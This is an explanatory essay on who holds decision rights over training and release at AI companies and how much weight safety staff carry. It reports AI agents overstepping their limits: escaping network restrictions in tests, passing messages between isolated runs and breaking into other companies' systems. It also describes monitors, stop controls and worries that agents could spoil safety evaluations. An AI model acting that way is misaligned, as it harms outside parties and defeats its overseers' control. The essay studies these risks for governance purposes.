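# Decision rights and the weight given to safety expertise in AI companies

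## What decision rights are, and why safety knowledge may not reach the decision

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build large AI models and employ safety staff, whose main work is to find, measure or reduce the dangers of those models. At several points, someone has to decide whether to start training a model, continue training it, use it inside the company or sell access to it. The allocation of decision rights determines who decides. How much the safety staff's judgement counts is a partly separate matter, because people can have a great deal of influence without the power to decide, or almost none even when the rules require their signature. Economists and sociologists studied both matters in ordinary firms and in dangerous operations such as naval aviation long before today's AI companies existed, and much of the vocabulary comes from their work.

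### One release and three people

Suppose that a company means to release a new model on a Thursday. (The case is invented, though some of its details resemble events of 2026.)

A member of the safety staff has tested the model for ten days. In 3 of 400 trial runs, it got past the limits on its network access and reached a computer outside the test environment. She has read the records of those runs and cannot yet explain the behaviour. She also knows that the tests on longer tasks, where she expects more of it, will not finish before Thursday. She wants two more weeks. She is responsible for the test report, and if something goes wrong later, people will ask what she wrote in it.

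The research leader, who directed the training, knows that his team built the test environment in a hurry and that it has leaked before. He suspects the fault is there rather than in the model, and he may be right. He also wants the release finished, because rerunning her tests would use the chips he plans to train the next model on, and he is responsible for delivering that model on time and making sure it beats its rivals.

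The commercial manager knows that two large customers have planned their own launches around the date and that a competitor will probably release something the same month. She is responsible for revenue and wants to keep the date. She has no opinion about network access, and 3 in 400 looks to her like a small number.

At this company the chief executive has the last word on releases. On Wednesday evening he gets a two-page summary.

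### Formal and real authority

The economists Jensen and Meckling (1992), in *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure*, define a decision right as "the right to decide on and to take an action", and say its holder can count on the decision taking effect. In the example, the chief executive holds this right because engineers open the model to customers if he approves. The tester holds no decision right, however forcefully she recommends a delay, because the release goes ahead unless he agrees with her. Jensen and Meckling add that "right" has no moral content here, so knowing who holds the right to release a model does not settle who ought to hold it. They also point out that employees, unlike owners, can seldom sell the rights they exercise, so a company has to find other ways to influence how employees use those rights, chiefly by measuring and rewarding performance.

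*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, actual control over the decision, and traces the gap between them to information. A superior can always overrule a subordinate. But if the subordinate knows much more than she does and wants roughly what she wants, she will approve the subordinate's proposal for fear of choosing something worse. She is more likely to do this when she is overloaded or the decision is urgent.

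Aghion and Tirole's basic model has one superior and one subordinate. Here the chief executive has two subordinates, who disagree and who both know far more than he does about those three runs. If he accepts the research leader's explanation, the research leader has in effect decided the matter, although no document gives him that power. Rewriting the rules might not change much. The company could give the tester formal authority of her own by requiring her signature on every release. But if the results reached her three days before launch, she would be in the position of the outside thesis jurors Aghion and Tirole mention in a footnote, who usually have to accept the thesis if they wait for the finished document before getting involved.

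### Knowledge that does not travel

The tester can tell the chief executive what she found, and the summary probably contains the figure of 3 in 400, but this may not transfer her knowledge in Jensen and Meckling's sense. They count knowledge as transferred only when the recipient understands it well enough to act on it, and they observe that buying a physics book does not transfer physics to the buyer. They call knowledge that is hard to transfer "specific" and knowledge that is easy to transfer, such as prices and quantities, "general".

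In the release decision, this distinction puts the safety side at a disadvantage that has nothing to do with anyone's motives. A launch date and a revenue forecast fit on one line and lose little as they move up the company. The tester's knowledge is harder to pass on because it consists of a feel for which failures are odd, built up over ten days of reading records, and a sense of what the unfinished tests might have found. The number from the tests reaches the decision maker without most of its meaning.

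Unless someone knows beforehand that a fact is crucial, it can reach the right person only as part of a large body of material, most of which nobody will ever use. The relevant cost is therefore that of transferring all the material. This is easy to miss after an accident, when, as Jensen and Meckling note, it often looks as if one crucial fact could have reached the right person at almost no cost.

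*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case at OpenAI, drawing on a brief from a scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly. Between May and July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) in the company's internal training and cybersecurity tests got round network restrictions and exchanged messages between runs that were meant to stay separate. They also compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engineers had noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. Giving them the power to stop the tests in May would not, by itself, have helped, because they did not yet understand what the traffic meant.

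Jensen and Meckling see two ways to bring knowledge and decisions together: passing the knowledge to the person who decides, or giving the decision to the person who has the knowledge. Test reports and review meetings are attempts at the first. The best-known example of the second comes from aircraft carriers.

### Deference to expertise

In the mid-1980s a group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, began to study organisations that ran dangerous technology with far fewer disasters than theory led them to expect. The group, which the psychologist Karl Weick soon joined, called these high-reliability organisations. According to *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project* (Bourrier, 2011), the first three were the American air traffic control system, the Pacific Gas and Electric Company's power operations, and flight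 operations on two nuclear-powered aircraft carriers; the company's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant was added later.

An aircraft carrier is formally a steep hierarchy. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, expected to find it run by formal rules, and often it was, except when aircraft were flying. Then the crew acted as if rank mattered much less. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on the flight deck could suspend operations immediately without asking anyone, and in the right circumstances had a duty to, because things on the deck can happen too fast for an appeal up the chain of command. Superiors might later review his judgement and even criticise it, but they did not punish him for being wrong, and they often congratulated him publicly if he was right.

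Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, a colleague at the University of Michigan, later turned such observations into a general principle. In 1999 they called it "underspecification of structures". Psych Safety's guide to the literature notes that it became "deference to expertise" in their book *Managing the Unexpected*. *Organizing for Reliable Work*, a digest of their ideas on the website of Traficom, Finland's transport agency, describes how the hierarchy loosens in periods of high tempo and decisions "migrate" to the people with the relevant expertise. The usual hierarchy returns when the danger passes. The University of Michigan's *Managing the Unexpected*, a summary for managers, advises them to give leadership and the power to act in troubled times to the person or team with the most expertise and experience, and not to let rank or status alone determine who decides.

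The sailor on deck has only the power to halt flying and cannot order a launch. Halting also causes little disruption, because flying can resume once someone has looked at the problem, whereas the tester's two weeks would lose the company customers and computing time. The arrangement also depends on an enormous amount of practice. Rochlin and colleagues describe the ship as one gigantic school, in which nearly everyone is teaching and learning at once. They saw visibly higher risks to people and equipment when the Navy cut one carrier's preparation by "only" two weeks to save money. A company could copy the stop rule more easily than the training that supports it.

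### Sagan's objection, and the reply

Scott Sagan, a political scientist, criticised this picture in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of accidents and near-accidents with American nuclear weapons. He took up the rival theory of the sociologist Charles Perrow, who held that some serious accidents are unavoidable in systems with complex, tightly linked parts, however good the management. Sagan's publisher, Princeton University Press, says he found "a hidden history of frightening 'close calls'" in formerly classified archives. He objects that the Berkeley account leaves out politics, because the units within an organisation have interests of their own. People who report a near-disaster may be blamed for it, and secrecy keeps others from learning from it. An organisation may therefore have a clean record because nobody reported its problems. In the invented case, the research leader's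 own team built the leaky test environment, so he has a reason, perhaps one he hardly notices, to prefer a short report.

Perrow also thought the Berkeley researchers had grown too close to the crews they studied. This criticism has some merit, but his side's method had a weakness too. Bourrier observes that Perrow and Sagan relied on documents written after the event, while the Berkeley group also interviewed people and watched them work. Records of mishaps rarely include the uneventful days when a sailor stopped flight operations and was thanked for it.

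La Porte replied in 1994 that the two theories did not compete and that his group's research followed on from Perrow's. Perrow rejected this. The more useful part of the defence is that the original claim was narrow. The founders used "high-reliability organisation" to mean one that society holds to a norm of operating without failure, and Bourrier notes that they never counted NASA as one. Rochlin disliked the label and preferred "reliability-seeking". Roberts, in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, adds that the group studied subunits, which may not be representative of the organisations around them.

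That answers Sagan fairly well for carrier decks, but it leaves considerable room to doubt that the lesson transfers. The researchers picked organisations they already believed to be performing well and did not set out to test a large sample, so their work shows that deference to expertise can operate under pressure, but not that it kept the crews safe. In AI companies, top management makes release decisions, and it is far removed from the kind of crew the researchers watched. AI developers are also racing one another to release, and hardly operate under a norm of zero failure.

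### What is different about AI

People can defer to an expert only if they can tell who the expert is. On a flight deck they mostly can, because everyone recognizes a loose tool near a jet engine as a hazard. In AI, people disagree even about whether there is a hazard and how large it is. Evan Hubinger has stayed in his job leading alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, where he tests the methods for making models behave as intended to see whether they work. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that he puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above ten per cent, and that he says his company has no plan yet for keeping superintelligent systems aligned. Others in the industry reply that companies need to get the engineering right, with independent evaluators asking questions, but don't need to slow down.

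Job titles do not settle who the expert is. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 saying that the laboratories were "gambling with our lives", worked on pretraining, the first and largest phase of building a model, and not on safety. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did safety research before he ran a company. The research leader in the example may understand better than the tester how the model developed its tendency to leave the network. The two may differ less in what they know than in what they are responsible for, and the rule "defer to the expert" does not address that difference.

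Forecasters of severe harm also cannot build the track record that earns deference elsewhere. The sailor's superiors can look at the deck and judge his call the same day, but nobody can do that with a forecast of a ten per cent chance of catastrophe within a decade. If the decade passes without one, that is only weak evidence against the forecast, which gave that outcome a 90 per cent chance. If the catastrophe happens, nobody will be checking forecasts.

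Predictions of lesser failures do get tested. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 records of its own evaluations after OpenAI's disclosure and found three incidents, later four, in which its models had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. A tester who had predicted such incidents would deserve more weight next time, but how much more is hard to say because the next model will be different. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), who criticise both Perrow and the Berkeley school, list stable technical processes among the features claimed for high-reliability organisations. Aircraft carriers did switch from propeller planes to jets, but their crews had years at sea to relearn the work. The UN panel concluded that having stopped the OpenAI incident offers no assurance that people can keep control of more capable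 systems.

### From training to release

The Thursday meeting comes late in a long sequence. In pretraining, a model learns from vast amounts of text and other data, on thousands of chips, for weeks or months. In post-training, developers shape the model's behaviour with examples and ratings, and by rewarding success on practice tasks. Testers look for dangerous abilities in early versions and again near the end. The company's own staff then use the model for their work, which is called internal deployment, often before any outsider does. Release may mean an app, paid access for other companies' software, or publication of the model's weights, the numbers that make it up. A company can later restrict or withdraw the app or paid access, but it cannot recall published weights.

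Each step involves a go/no-go decision, with many smaller decisions in between. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, and they say the earlier ones include which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor. Harm can also occur before release, as when the OpenAI agents reached another company's systems during training and testing. In the invented case, someone decided weeks earlier how many days the tester would get, quite possibly without thinking of it as a safety decision.

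Developers try to settle part of this beforehand in a frontier safety framework, a company's published rules on which model capabilities require which safeguards, and who decides. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. Typically, the company names a dangerous ability, such as giving a novice serious help towards a biological weapon, and describes the level at which it would become a grave concern. Testers then measure how close a model comes to that level. If the model reaches it, the company must have certain protections in place before developing the model further or releasing it, such as stronger security against theft of the weights or filters that block dangerous requests. A designated person or body judges whether the protections are good enough.

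A threshold lets the company decide how it will respond before there is a launch date to defend. Rosenbacke and colleagues make a similar point about stock exchanges, which halt trading at levels set in advance so that nobody has to decide in the middle of a panic. A threshold also turns some of the tester's specific knowledge into general knowledge, because "the model has crossed the line" fits in a two-page summary as easily as a revenue forecast. But thresholds work only for dangers that the drafters foresaw, and someone still has to judge whether the tests were adequate. If the company's framework has no threshold for a model that slips out of its test environment, the three runs go into the report as an observation, and the chief executive can give them whatever weight he likes.

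## Who holds which decisions at the leading developers

In the invented case, everyone had the Thursday release in the calendar. A developer has at least eight kinds of decision to assign, though, and many of them come up when nobody has called a meeting:

- starting a training run, and continuing it once early results are in;
- classifying a model's capabilities, which means judging whether it has reached one of the framework's thresholds;
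- accepting the safeguards as good enough for that level;
- deploying the model internally;
- releasing it, in what form and to whom;
- stopping a system that is already running;
- classifying an incident, which means judging whether an odd event counts as one and how serious it is;
- changing the framework itself.

The decision to stop a running system and the decision to change the framework need different owners. Someone has to be able to stop the system within minutes at any hour, whereas a change to the framework can usually wait for the next board meeting.

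Classifying a model's capabilities gets less attention than deciding whether to release it, but the classification can determine whether the model is monitored. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. Because that misjudgment was enough to leave the model unmonitored, nobody at OpenAI need have decided to leave a dangerous model unwatched.

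Regulators now push companies to write down who is responsible for what. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, has compared company frameworks with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies that sign the code commit to define, assign and document responsibility for severe risks at every level of the organisation, and to base go/no-go decisions on whether those risks are acceptable.

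### OpenAI: who judges and who decides

OpenAI has published enough to show who holds most of the decisions on the list. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) assigns most of the judgments to the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI describes this as a cross-functional group of company leaders, so it is not made up only of safety staff.

The Group settles some matters itself. It decides whether a model falls under the framework when that is unclear, and it approves the threat models, which are accounts of how a capability could lead to severe harm. It reads a report of the test results and determines whether the model has crossed a threshold, or asks for deeper tests first. There are two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI.

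When the Group reviews safeguards, it can find them sufficient and recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find them insufficient and propose something better. All its recommendations go to "OpenAI Leadership", which can approve or reject them. A committee of the board oversees these decisions and may reverse them.

The power to classify models may give the Group more influence than it appears to. Once the Group classifies a model as High, leadership must claim that the safeguards are sufficient before releasing it, because OpenAI has publicly promised not to release such a model otherwise. OpenAI also commits to documenting the Group's reasoning and giving employees a summary on request, with limits for sensitive material, so an override would be hard to hide from staff.

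Other parts of the framework could weaken safety precautions. The Group must try to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk, so a tester who wants two more weeks would have to argue against that requirement. OpenAI may also lower its required safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without them. To do so, it must rigorously confirm the facts, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the adjustment, and remain more protective than the rival. The clause identifies the decision maker only as "we".

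This scheme would only partly cover the invented tester's three runs. OpenAI lists a model's tendency to undermine its safeguards as a "research category", meaning that the company studies the problem but has set no High or Critical threshold for it. The planned response applies only if the model has already reached High or Critical in one of the three main fields. In that case, the company must show that its safeguards would withstand the behaviour.

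### Training runs and the unfinished rewrite

The 2025 framework's one firm rule on training is that if a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The company wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

It does not seem to have managed this. Constantin reports that OpenAI announced a rewrite of the framework on 18 August 2026 because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classified the Astra model as Critical in cybersecurity under the old framework. OpenAI appears not to have published the new version by mid-November. The published framework contained no standard for Critical safeguards, so whoever set that standard for Astra was in effect also deciding whether work on the model could continue.

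OpenAI has also been adding requirements by other routes. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed the principle that no frontier run of reinforcement learning, the reward-based part of post-training, should continue without structured safety documentation. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. OpenAI called this an aspiration and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practice, so in September the requirement was closer to a stated intention than a rule.

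OpenAI's language was firmer by 18 November. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company has introduced safety cases and requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. A model also needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal deployment, and another before release. These requirements narrow a gap in the 2025 framework, which gave an internal-only agent that substantially advanced the frontier as an example of what it covered. That left room to argue about whether it also covered less capable systems.

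But requiring a document is not a safeguard unless someone who reads it and finds it inadequate can stop the run. Under the 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group has to assess the safeguards for every release the framework covers. OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Group and overseen by the board committee. If "may" has its usual meaning, someone else now has the right to decide which of the newer reviews the Group sees.

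### Stopping a system and naming an incident

OpenAI has gone furthest beyond treating safety expertise as advice in its rules for stopping a system. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes how they work. Classifiers continuously monitor the model's activity and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine what the model did and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. Likely violations of critical security boundaries go to the safety, security and research teams, which the company expects to pause the activity unless they can determine within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive.

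The people who want to continue therefore have to make their case, and if nobody knows what happened, the run stops. In the hypothetical case, the research leader would have had to show quickly that the test environment was leaking, not just believe that it probably was. The rule does include research teams, whose runs could be stopped, among those judging the alarm. It covers reinforcement learning and tool-using evaluations for models at or above the level of a model called Sol, and since August it has also covered all tool use by Astra.

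According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the November announcement, OpenAI has backed the rule with a "Control Room" that can cut off further output from research models within 35 seconds of a stop order. It works through the shared infrastructure the models run on, so each research project doesn't need its own off switch. The longer delay comes before the order, and could last an hour if both of the 30-minute limits run out.

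The relevant source for the last two items on the list is OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European law. OpenAI (2026) said at the time that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for the most serious risks. For incidents, the company refers to an internal response plan with procedures for judging whether an event qualifies as an incident, how severe it is and which teams to notify. It does not name the people who make those judgements. This matters because an event that nobody has classified as serious tends not to reach anyone senior, as the engineers who noticed odd traffic in May discovered.

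OpenAI is more specific about changes to the Frontier Governance Framework. It lets the Safety Advisory Group, the heads of safety systems and of preparedness, the chief officers for information security and compliance, the general counsel and executive leadership propose them. But the legal department oversees the process and decides which updates the document needs to remain adequate. Material changes go to the board committee and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary "for oversight", and the company publishes them within 30 days. The preparedness side may also carry less weight than the list of proposers suggests. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, though the company says the team remains.

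### The other companies

The other developers' published rules cover fewer of these questions. The table shows who handles risk and release decisions under the 2025 editions, based largely on the Future of Life Institute's summaries. It will go out of date quickly, since Google DeepMind promises to update its framework at least once a year and Anthropic replaced the edition shown here in February 2026.

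| Company and edition | Who reviews or recommends | Who decides | Who oversees or may reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI Leadership | Board's Safety and Security Committee, which may reverse a decision |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025) | Outside experts give input on the assessments | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board of directors and Long-Term Benefit Trust review the decisions |
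| Google DeepMind, councils as named in version 2.0 | No separate recommending body named | One or more of three councils approve the response plan | AGI Safety Council periodically reviews how the company applies the framework |
| Meta, version 1.1 (July 2025) | Research and product teams, with a mixed review group as needed | A leadership team, members not stated | No separate body named |
| xAI (August 2025) | "Risk owners" for particular risks | Not defined | No body named |

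Anthropic is unusual in naming a risk official alongside the chief executive as a decision-maker. The Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) works to reduce catastrophic risk, mainly by making sure that the company designs its Responsible Scaling Policy well and carries it out. Under version 2.2 of the policy, the two decided whether to proceed, and their decisions then went to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, before the company moved forward. A rule that the decision is "made by the CEO and RSO" does not settle the important question of what happens when they disagree.

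The Officer's influence begins well before a release. In 2025 the Officer oversaw the decision that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not need a comprehensive capability assessment, because it fell short of the policy's "notably more capable" threshold. Anthropic ran automated tests and compared the model with earlier ones before reaching that view. Still, forgoing the full assessment limits the evidence available to everyone else later.

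The post seems to have survived the move to version 3 of the policy. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, November 2026) still lists Responsible Scaling Officers among the senior people who hold consequential go/no-go decisions, though the Officer's powers may have changed since 2025.

Google DeepMind's arrangement is less clear. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company draws up a response plan and submits it for approval to "appropriate corporate governance bodies such as" its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, "and/or" Google's Trust and Compliance Council. An employee worried about a model could not tell from this wording which council must agree, or whether one is enough. It is also unclear whether approving the plan amounts to approving the model's release.

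At Meta, a leadership team approves a release, asks for more testing or halts it, but the company does not say who belongs to the team. xAI does not explain how it decides to deploy a model. It argues that the expected benefits of releasing a model may outweigh the risks that a particular benchmark identifies. This argument is reasonable but incomplete, because someone has to weigh the benefits against the risks, and xAI does not say who would be accountable for a mistake.

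METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, quotes Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework on classification in its comparison *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Microsoft rates each capability it tracks as low, medium, high or critical, and uses the rating to inform its decisions on safeguards and deployment. It prefers qualitative thresholds because they are more flexible while methods of risk assessment are still developing. Flexible thresholds leave more to the judgement of whoever assigns the rating, which makes it more important to know who that is.

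### How outsiders score the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) is the most systematic attempt to grade these documents. The researchers, most of them at SaferAI, compared twelve companies' frameworks with established practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria, which cover how companies identify, analyse and treat risks and how they govern the whole process. Each of the 780 scores comes with a reason, supporting quotations and a suggested improvement.

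The marks are low, with an overall median of 18 per cent and a range from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic. The median for governance was 20 per cent. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company adopting the best practices found among the twelve would score 75 per cent on governance. That is 55 points above the median, the widest gap under any of the four headings. Between them, the companies have therefore already committed to most of what the graders were looking for on governance, but not all of it.

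Stelling and colleagues found it unclear who has the final decision or a veto. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero. Anthropic scored 75 per cent, while Microsoft, G42 and Cohere each scored 25 per cent for mentioning a similar role without describing it in detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, which checks whether a company follows its own procedures.

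The Future of Life Institute's comparison covers much the same ground, with headings for decision-making, challenge, audit, oversight, culture and transparency. It finds no mention of an audit function in Meta's or xAI's framework. The institute's better-known AI Safety Index is broader. Stelling and colleagues count 33 indicators in six domains, many of them about matters other than frameworks, so a company's overall grade is weak evidence of how it divides up its decisions.

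A high score shows that a company has made a commitment on paper. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that documents may not reflect practice, that they checked whether commitments were present but not how good they were, and that scoring involves judgement. A company could score well by describing a risk officer who is ignored, or score zero even though its chief executive has never overruled the testers.

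California law may even encourage vagueness, because it requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation. A company that says it "may consider" pausing can hardly break that commitment, unlike one that promises to pause in stated circumstances. Most of the twelve used such language for significant actions. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that this may be pragmatic, given how uncertain the technology is. Uncertainty justifies vagueness about thresholds and safeguards, which depend on what future models can do. It is a much weaker reason for not naming the person who decides, since a company can do that without knowing anything about its next model.

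### Going around the owner

Even when a company clearly assigns a decision, others may act without the decision-maker's approval. Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models before public release. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times that Microsoft had tested a version of Bing in India, and that he had heard it did so without the board's approval. Some OpenAI employees believed this version contained the unreleased GPT-4. Microsoft at first disputed Kokotajlo's account.

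If the account is right, the board held no decision right in Jensen and Meckling's sense, because it could not count on its decisions taking effect. Microsoft was supposed to get the board's approval for the test, but it had the search engine and the users, so it could run the test without that approval.

One remedy is to make approval a technical requirement. A company could set up its release software so that nobody can open a new model to users until the responsible body has entered its consent. OpenAI's Control Room applies a similar idea to stop orders, which take effect whether or not the research project cooperates. Such a lock would not restrict a partner with its own copy of the model.

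People can also avoid a decision's owner by describing the decision as something else. A team may present a new model as a minor update, and then the review never starts. OpenAI anticipated this in its 2025 framework, which covers incremental updates with unexpectedly large gains in capability and significant changes in how customers can use an existing model. Ambiguous cases go to the Safety Advisory Group, but somebody has to notice that a case is ambiguous and refer it, and often that will be the team that wants to ship the update.

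### Decisions that pass to AI agents

A decision can also change hands without anyone trying to bypass whoever holds it. Pistillo and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research use "handoff" to mean delegating AI research and development to AI agents inside the companies. This includes doing the work, reviewing it and making decisions, and it has gone much further in some of these activities than in others.

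Agents now do much of the work and most of the reviewing. They write more than 90 per cent of the code that Anthropic adds to its codebase, and about 30,000 were working at the company at any one time in August 2026. OpenAI's research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them.

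Companies have handed decisions to AI less than other work. Pistillo and colleagues report that people still set the higher-level direction of research and make the consequential go/no-go decisions. In their more alarming executive summary, they conclude that companies are increasingly handing over safety assessments and deployment decisions. They cite the share of Anthropic's AI research that its model Claude "leads", which rose from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent between February and August 2026. That figure does not support so strong a conclusion, because an agent can lead a research project without having any say over releases. The better evidence shows a handover at an early stage. In one Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment and people contributed little beyond the direction.

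However, real authority can move without any change in formal authority. Suppose an agent drafted the chief executive's two-page summary, using tests that other agents built and results that they filtered. He would still sign off on the release. But if agents also read the test records, he may have nobody in the company to consult who has the human tester's feel for an odd failure. Pistillo and colleagues note that agents already generate test data and environments, and summarise, filter and analyse evaluation results.

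OpenAI's procedure for stopping a run has the same feature. Its automated investigators review concerns before the human teams do, so whenever they dismiss one, they are in practice classifying the incident, even if no one explicitly gave them that power.

Aghion and Tirole's condition for relying on a better-informed subordinate is that the subordinate's goals roughly match one's own. Companies cannot yet establish this about their AI agents. Standard tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from ones that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned (to pursue goals their developers did not intend). Pistillo and colleagues worry that a misaligned agent in charge of authorisation could approve other agents for internal use with inadequate safeguards, or spoil the evaluations of its successor.

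The low rate of human review is not damning in itself, since banks do not have a person read every transaction either. The important figure is how often the monitors miss something a person would have stopped, which cannot be determined from the number of records people read. A company could estimate it by having staff read a random sample of the records the monitors did not flag.

Even so, the pressure to delegate is likely to grow. Anthropic reports that Claude's working sessions spend around 80 per cent of their time waiting for human input. As agents speed up everything else, each remaining human approval accounts for a larger share of the delay. A research leader who is tired of approving every experiment may let agents approve the small ones, and later the medium-sized ones. Agents may then gain the right to commit the company's computing power without the company ever deciding to give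 it to them.

Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report to the government on how far this has gone, especially in review and decision-making. A company could also keep an internal record of whether an agent may make each of the eight kinds of decision, only prepare material for it, or do neither, and who may change each entry.

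## Choosing between advice, veto and joint approval

Once a company has listed its decisions, it has to settle what its safety staff can do about each one. There are five main forms of authority:

- Advice: safety staff give their opinion, and the decision maker can disregard it without saying why.
- Advice with a written answer: the decision maker can still disregard it, but has to put the reasons in writing.
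- A right of escalation: safety staff can take an unresolved disagreement to someone higher up.
- A veto: safety staff can stop the action themselves. Joint approval gives a veto to everyone who has to sign.
- A rule fixed in advance: work stops unless someone shows that it meets an agreed standard of safety.

Suppose that on Wednesday evening at the invented company, the tester and the research leader still disagree about the three runs. If the tester can only advise, the chief executive reads the summary and can still release the model on Thursday. If he has to answer her in writing, he must explain why three unexplained escapes in 400 runs are acceptable, which he may be unable to do. A right of escalation would let her go to a committee of the board, but that would do little unless the release waited for the committee. With a veto, she would have to decide for herself whether to stop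 the launch, knowing the consequences. Under a rule fixed in advance, the model could not be released until the research leader showed that his test environment had leaked, so she would not need to stop the launch herself.

### The case for each

There is a good case for giving safety staff only an advisory role. The decision to release a model depends partly on matters that testers know little about, such as whether the new model is better protected than the one it replaces, or whether the company can pay for next year's safety research without the revenue. If one executive weighs all this, everyone knows whom to blame, whereas committee members can blame each other. Aghion and Tirole observe that firms have traditionally kept central control of decisions that affect the whole company, such as long-term investments, and delegated those that mostly affect one division, such as purchasing.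 The release of a major model affects the whole company. But the argument holds only if the executive is accountable to someone who can question or remove them.

A duty to answer safety advice in writing leaves the decision with the executive but makes the advice harder to ignore. The duty has failed if executives give the same answer to every objection. Aghion and Tirole describe a stronger form of this constraint, which they call contingent delegation. The subordinate goes ahead without prior approval, and stopping her later is difficult enough that the superior does it only when he thinks a lot is at stake. A safety hold could similarly take effect at once, and the chief executive could lift it only by giving reasons to the board. The company could make lifting the hold harder still by requiring two senior people to agree.

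Escalation saves senior people time because they see only the cases that others could not settle. It also gives both sides a reason to settle on terms they could defend to those senior people. However, the people who decide escalated cases may know even less than the chief executive. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) points out that many company directors work part-time and rely on management for information. It suggests that directors need an independent ally inside the company, such as the internal auditors or an ethics board.

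The case for a veto is strongest when nobody can reverse the action, as with publishing a model's weights. Someone with a veto can stop the action without having to persuade more senior people before a deadline. But the holder must be willing to use it against those people, and a junior employee may never dare to.

If a company sets a rule before it has a launch date to defend, its staff need less courage when the decision comes. The rule also puts the burden of proof on those who want to proceed, who often have the relevant information. In the example, the research leader's team built the test environment. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a rule for internal deployment. A company would apply the thresholds in its safety framework, which the paper calls "tripwires", before its own staff could use an advanced model. According to the paper, a company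 can learn whether a model is dangerous to use internally only by testing it first or by finding out when something goes wrong.

If the chief executive alone judges whether the evidence meets the standard, safety staff have little more than an advisory role, although the rule may make a poorly supported decision more embarrassing.

### What overruling does to the experts

An executive who often overrules his safety staff keeps his formal authority, but he may end up with less information. Aghion and Tirole show why with a mathematical model that distinguishes formal from real authority.

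In the model, a superior and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is best. For a release, the projects might be launching now, launching with tighter limits on network access, or launching to a few customers first. The harder each works, the more likely they are to find out. If the superior finds out, he chooses his own favourite, whatever the subordinate recommends. If only the subordinate finds out, the superior accepts her recommendation. If neither does, they do nothing.

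Her investigation therefore changes the outcome only when his has failed, which happens with probability 1 − E. If her favourite project is worth b to her, finding it is worth (1 − E)b, and she will put in only as much effort as that justifies. She therefore investigates less when he is more likely to know enough to overrule her.

This can leave him worse off. Suppose the best project is worth 100 to the executive, the tester's favourite is worth 90 to him on average, and her probability of finding out is 1 − E. If he never investigates, she always finds out, and he gets 90. If he finds out half the time, she also finds out only half the time. He then gets 100 in half the cases, 90 in a quarter and nothing in the remaining quarter. That averages 72.5, so he does more work and gets less. But if her favourite were worth only 40 to him, he would get 40 by not investigating and 60 by finding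 out half the time. Whether he should hold back depends on how closely their interests align.

Formal authority would give the tester more reason to investigate. She would then get her favourite option whenever she found out which one it was, and his choice would matter only when she hadn't. If his favourite gives her a fraction β of what her own would, finding out is worth (1 − βE)b to her. When E and β are both one half, that is 0.75b, compared with 0.5b when he can overrule her.

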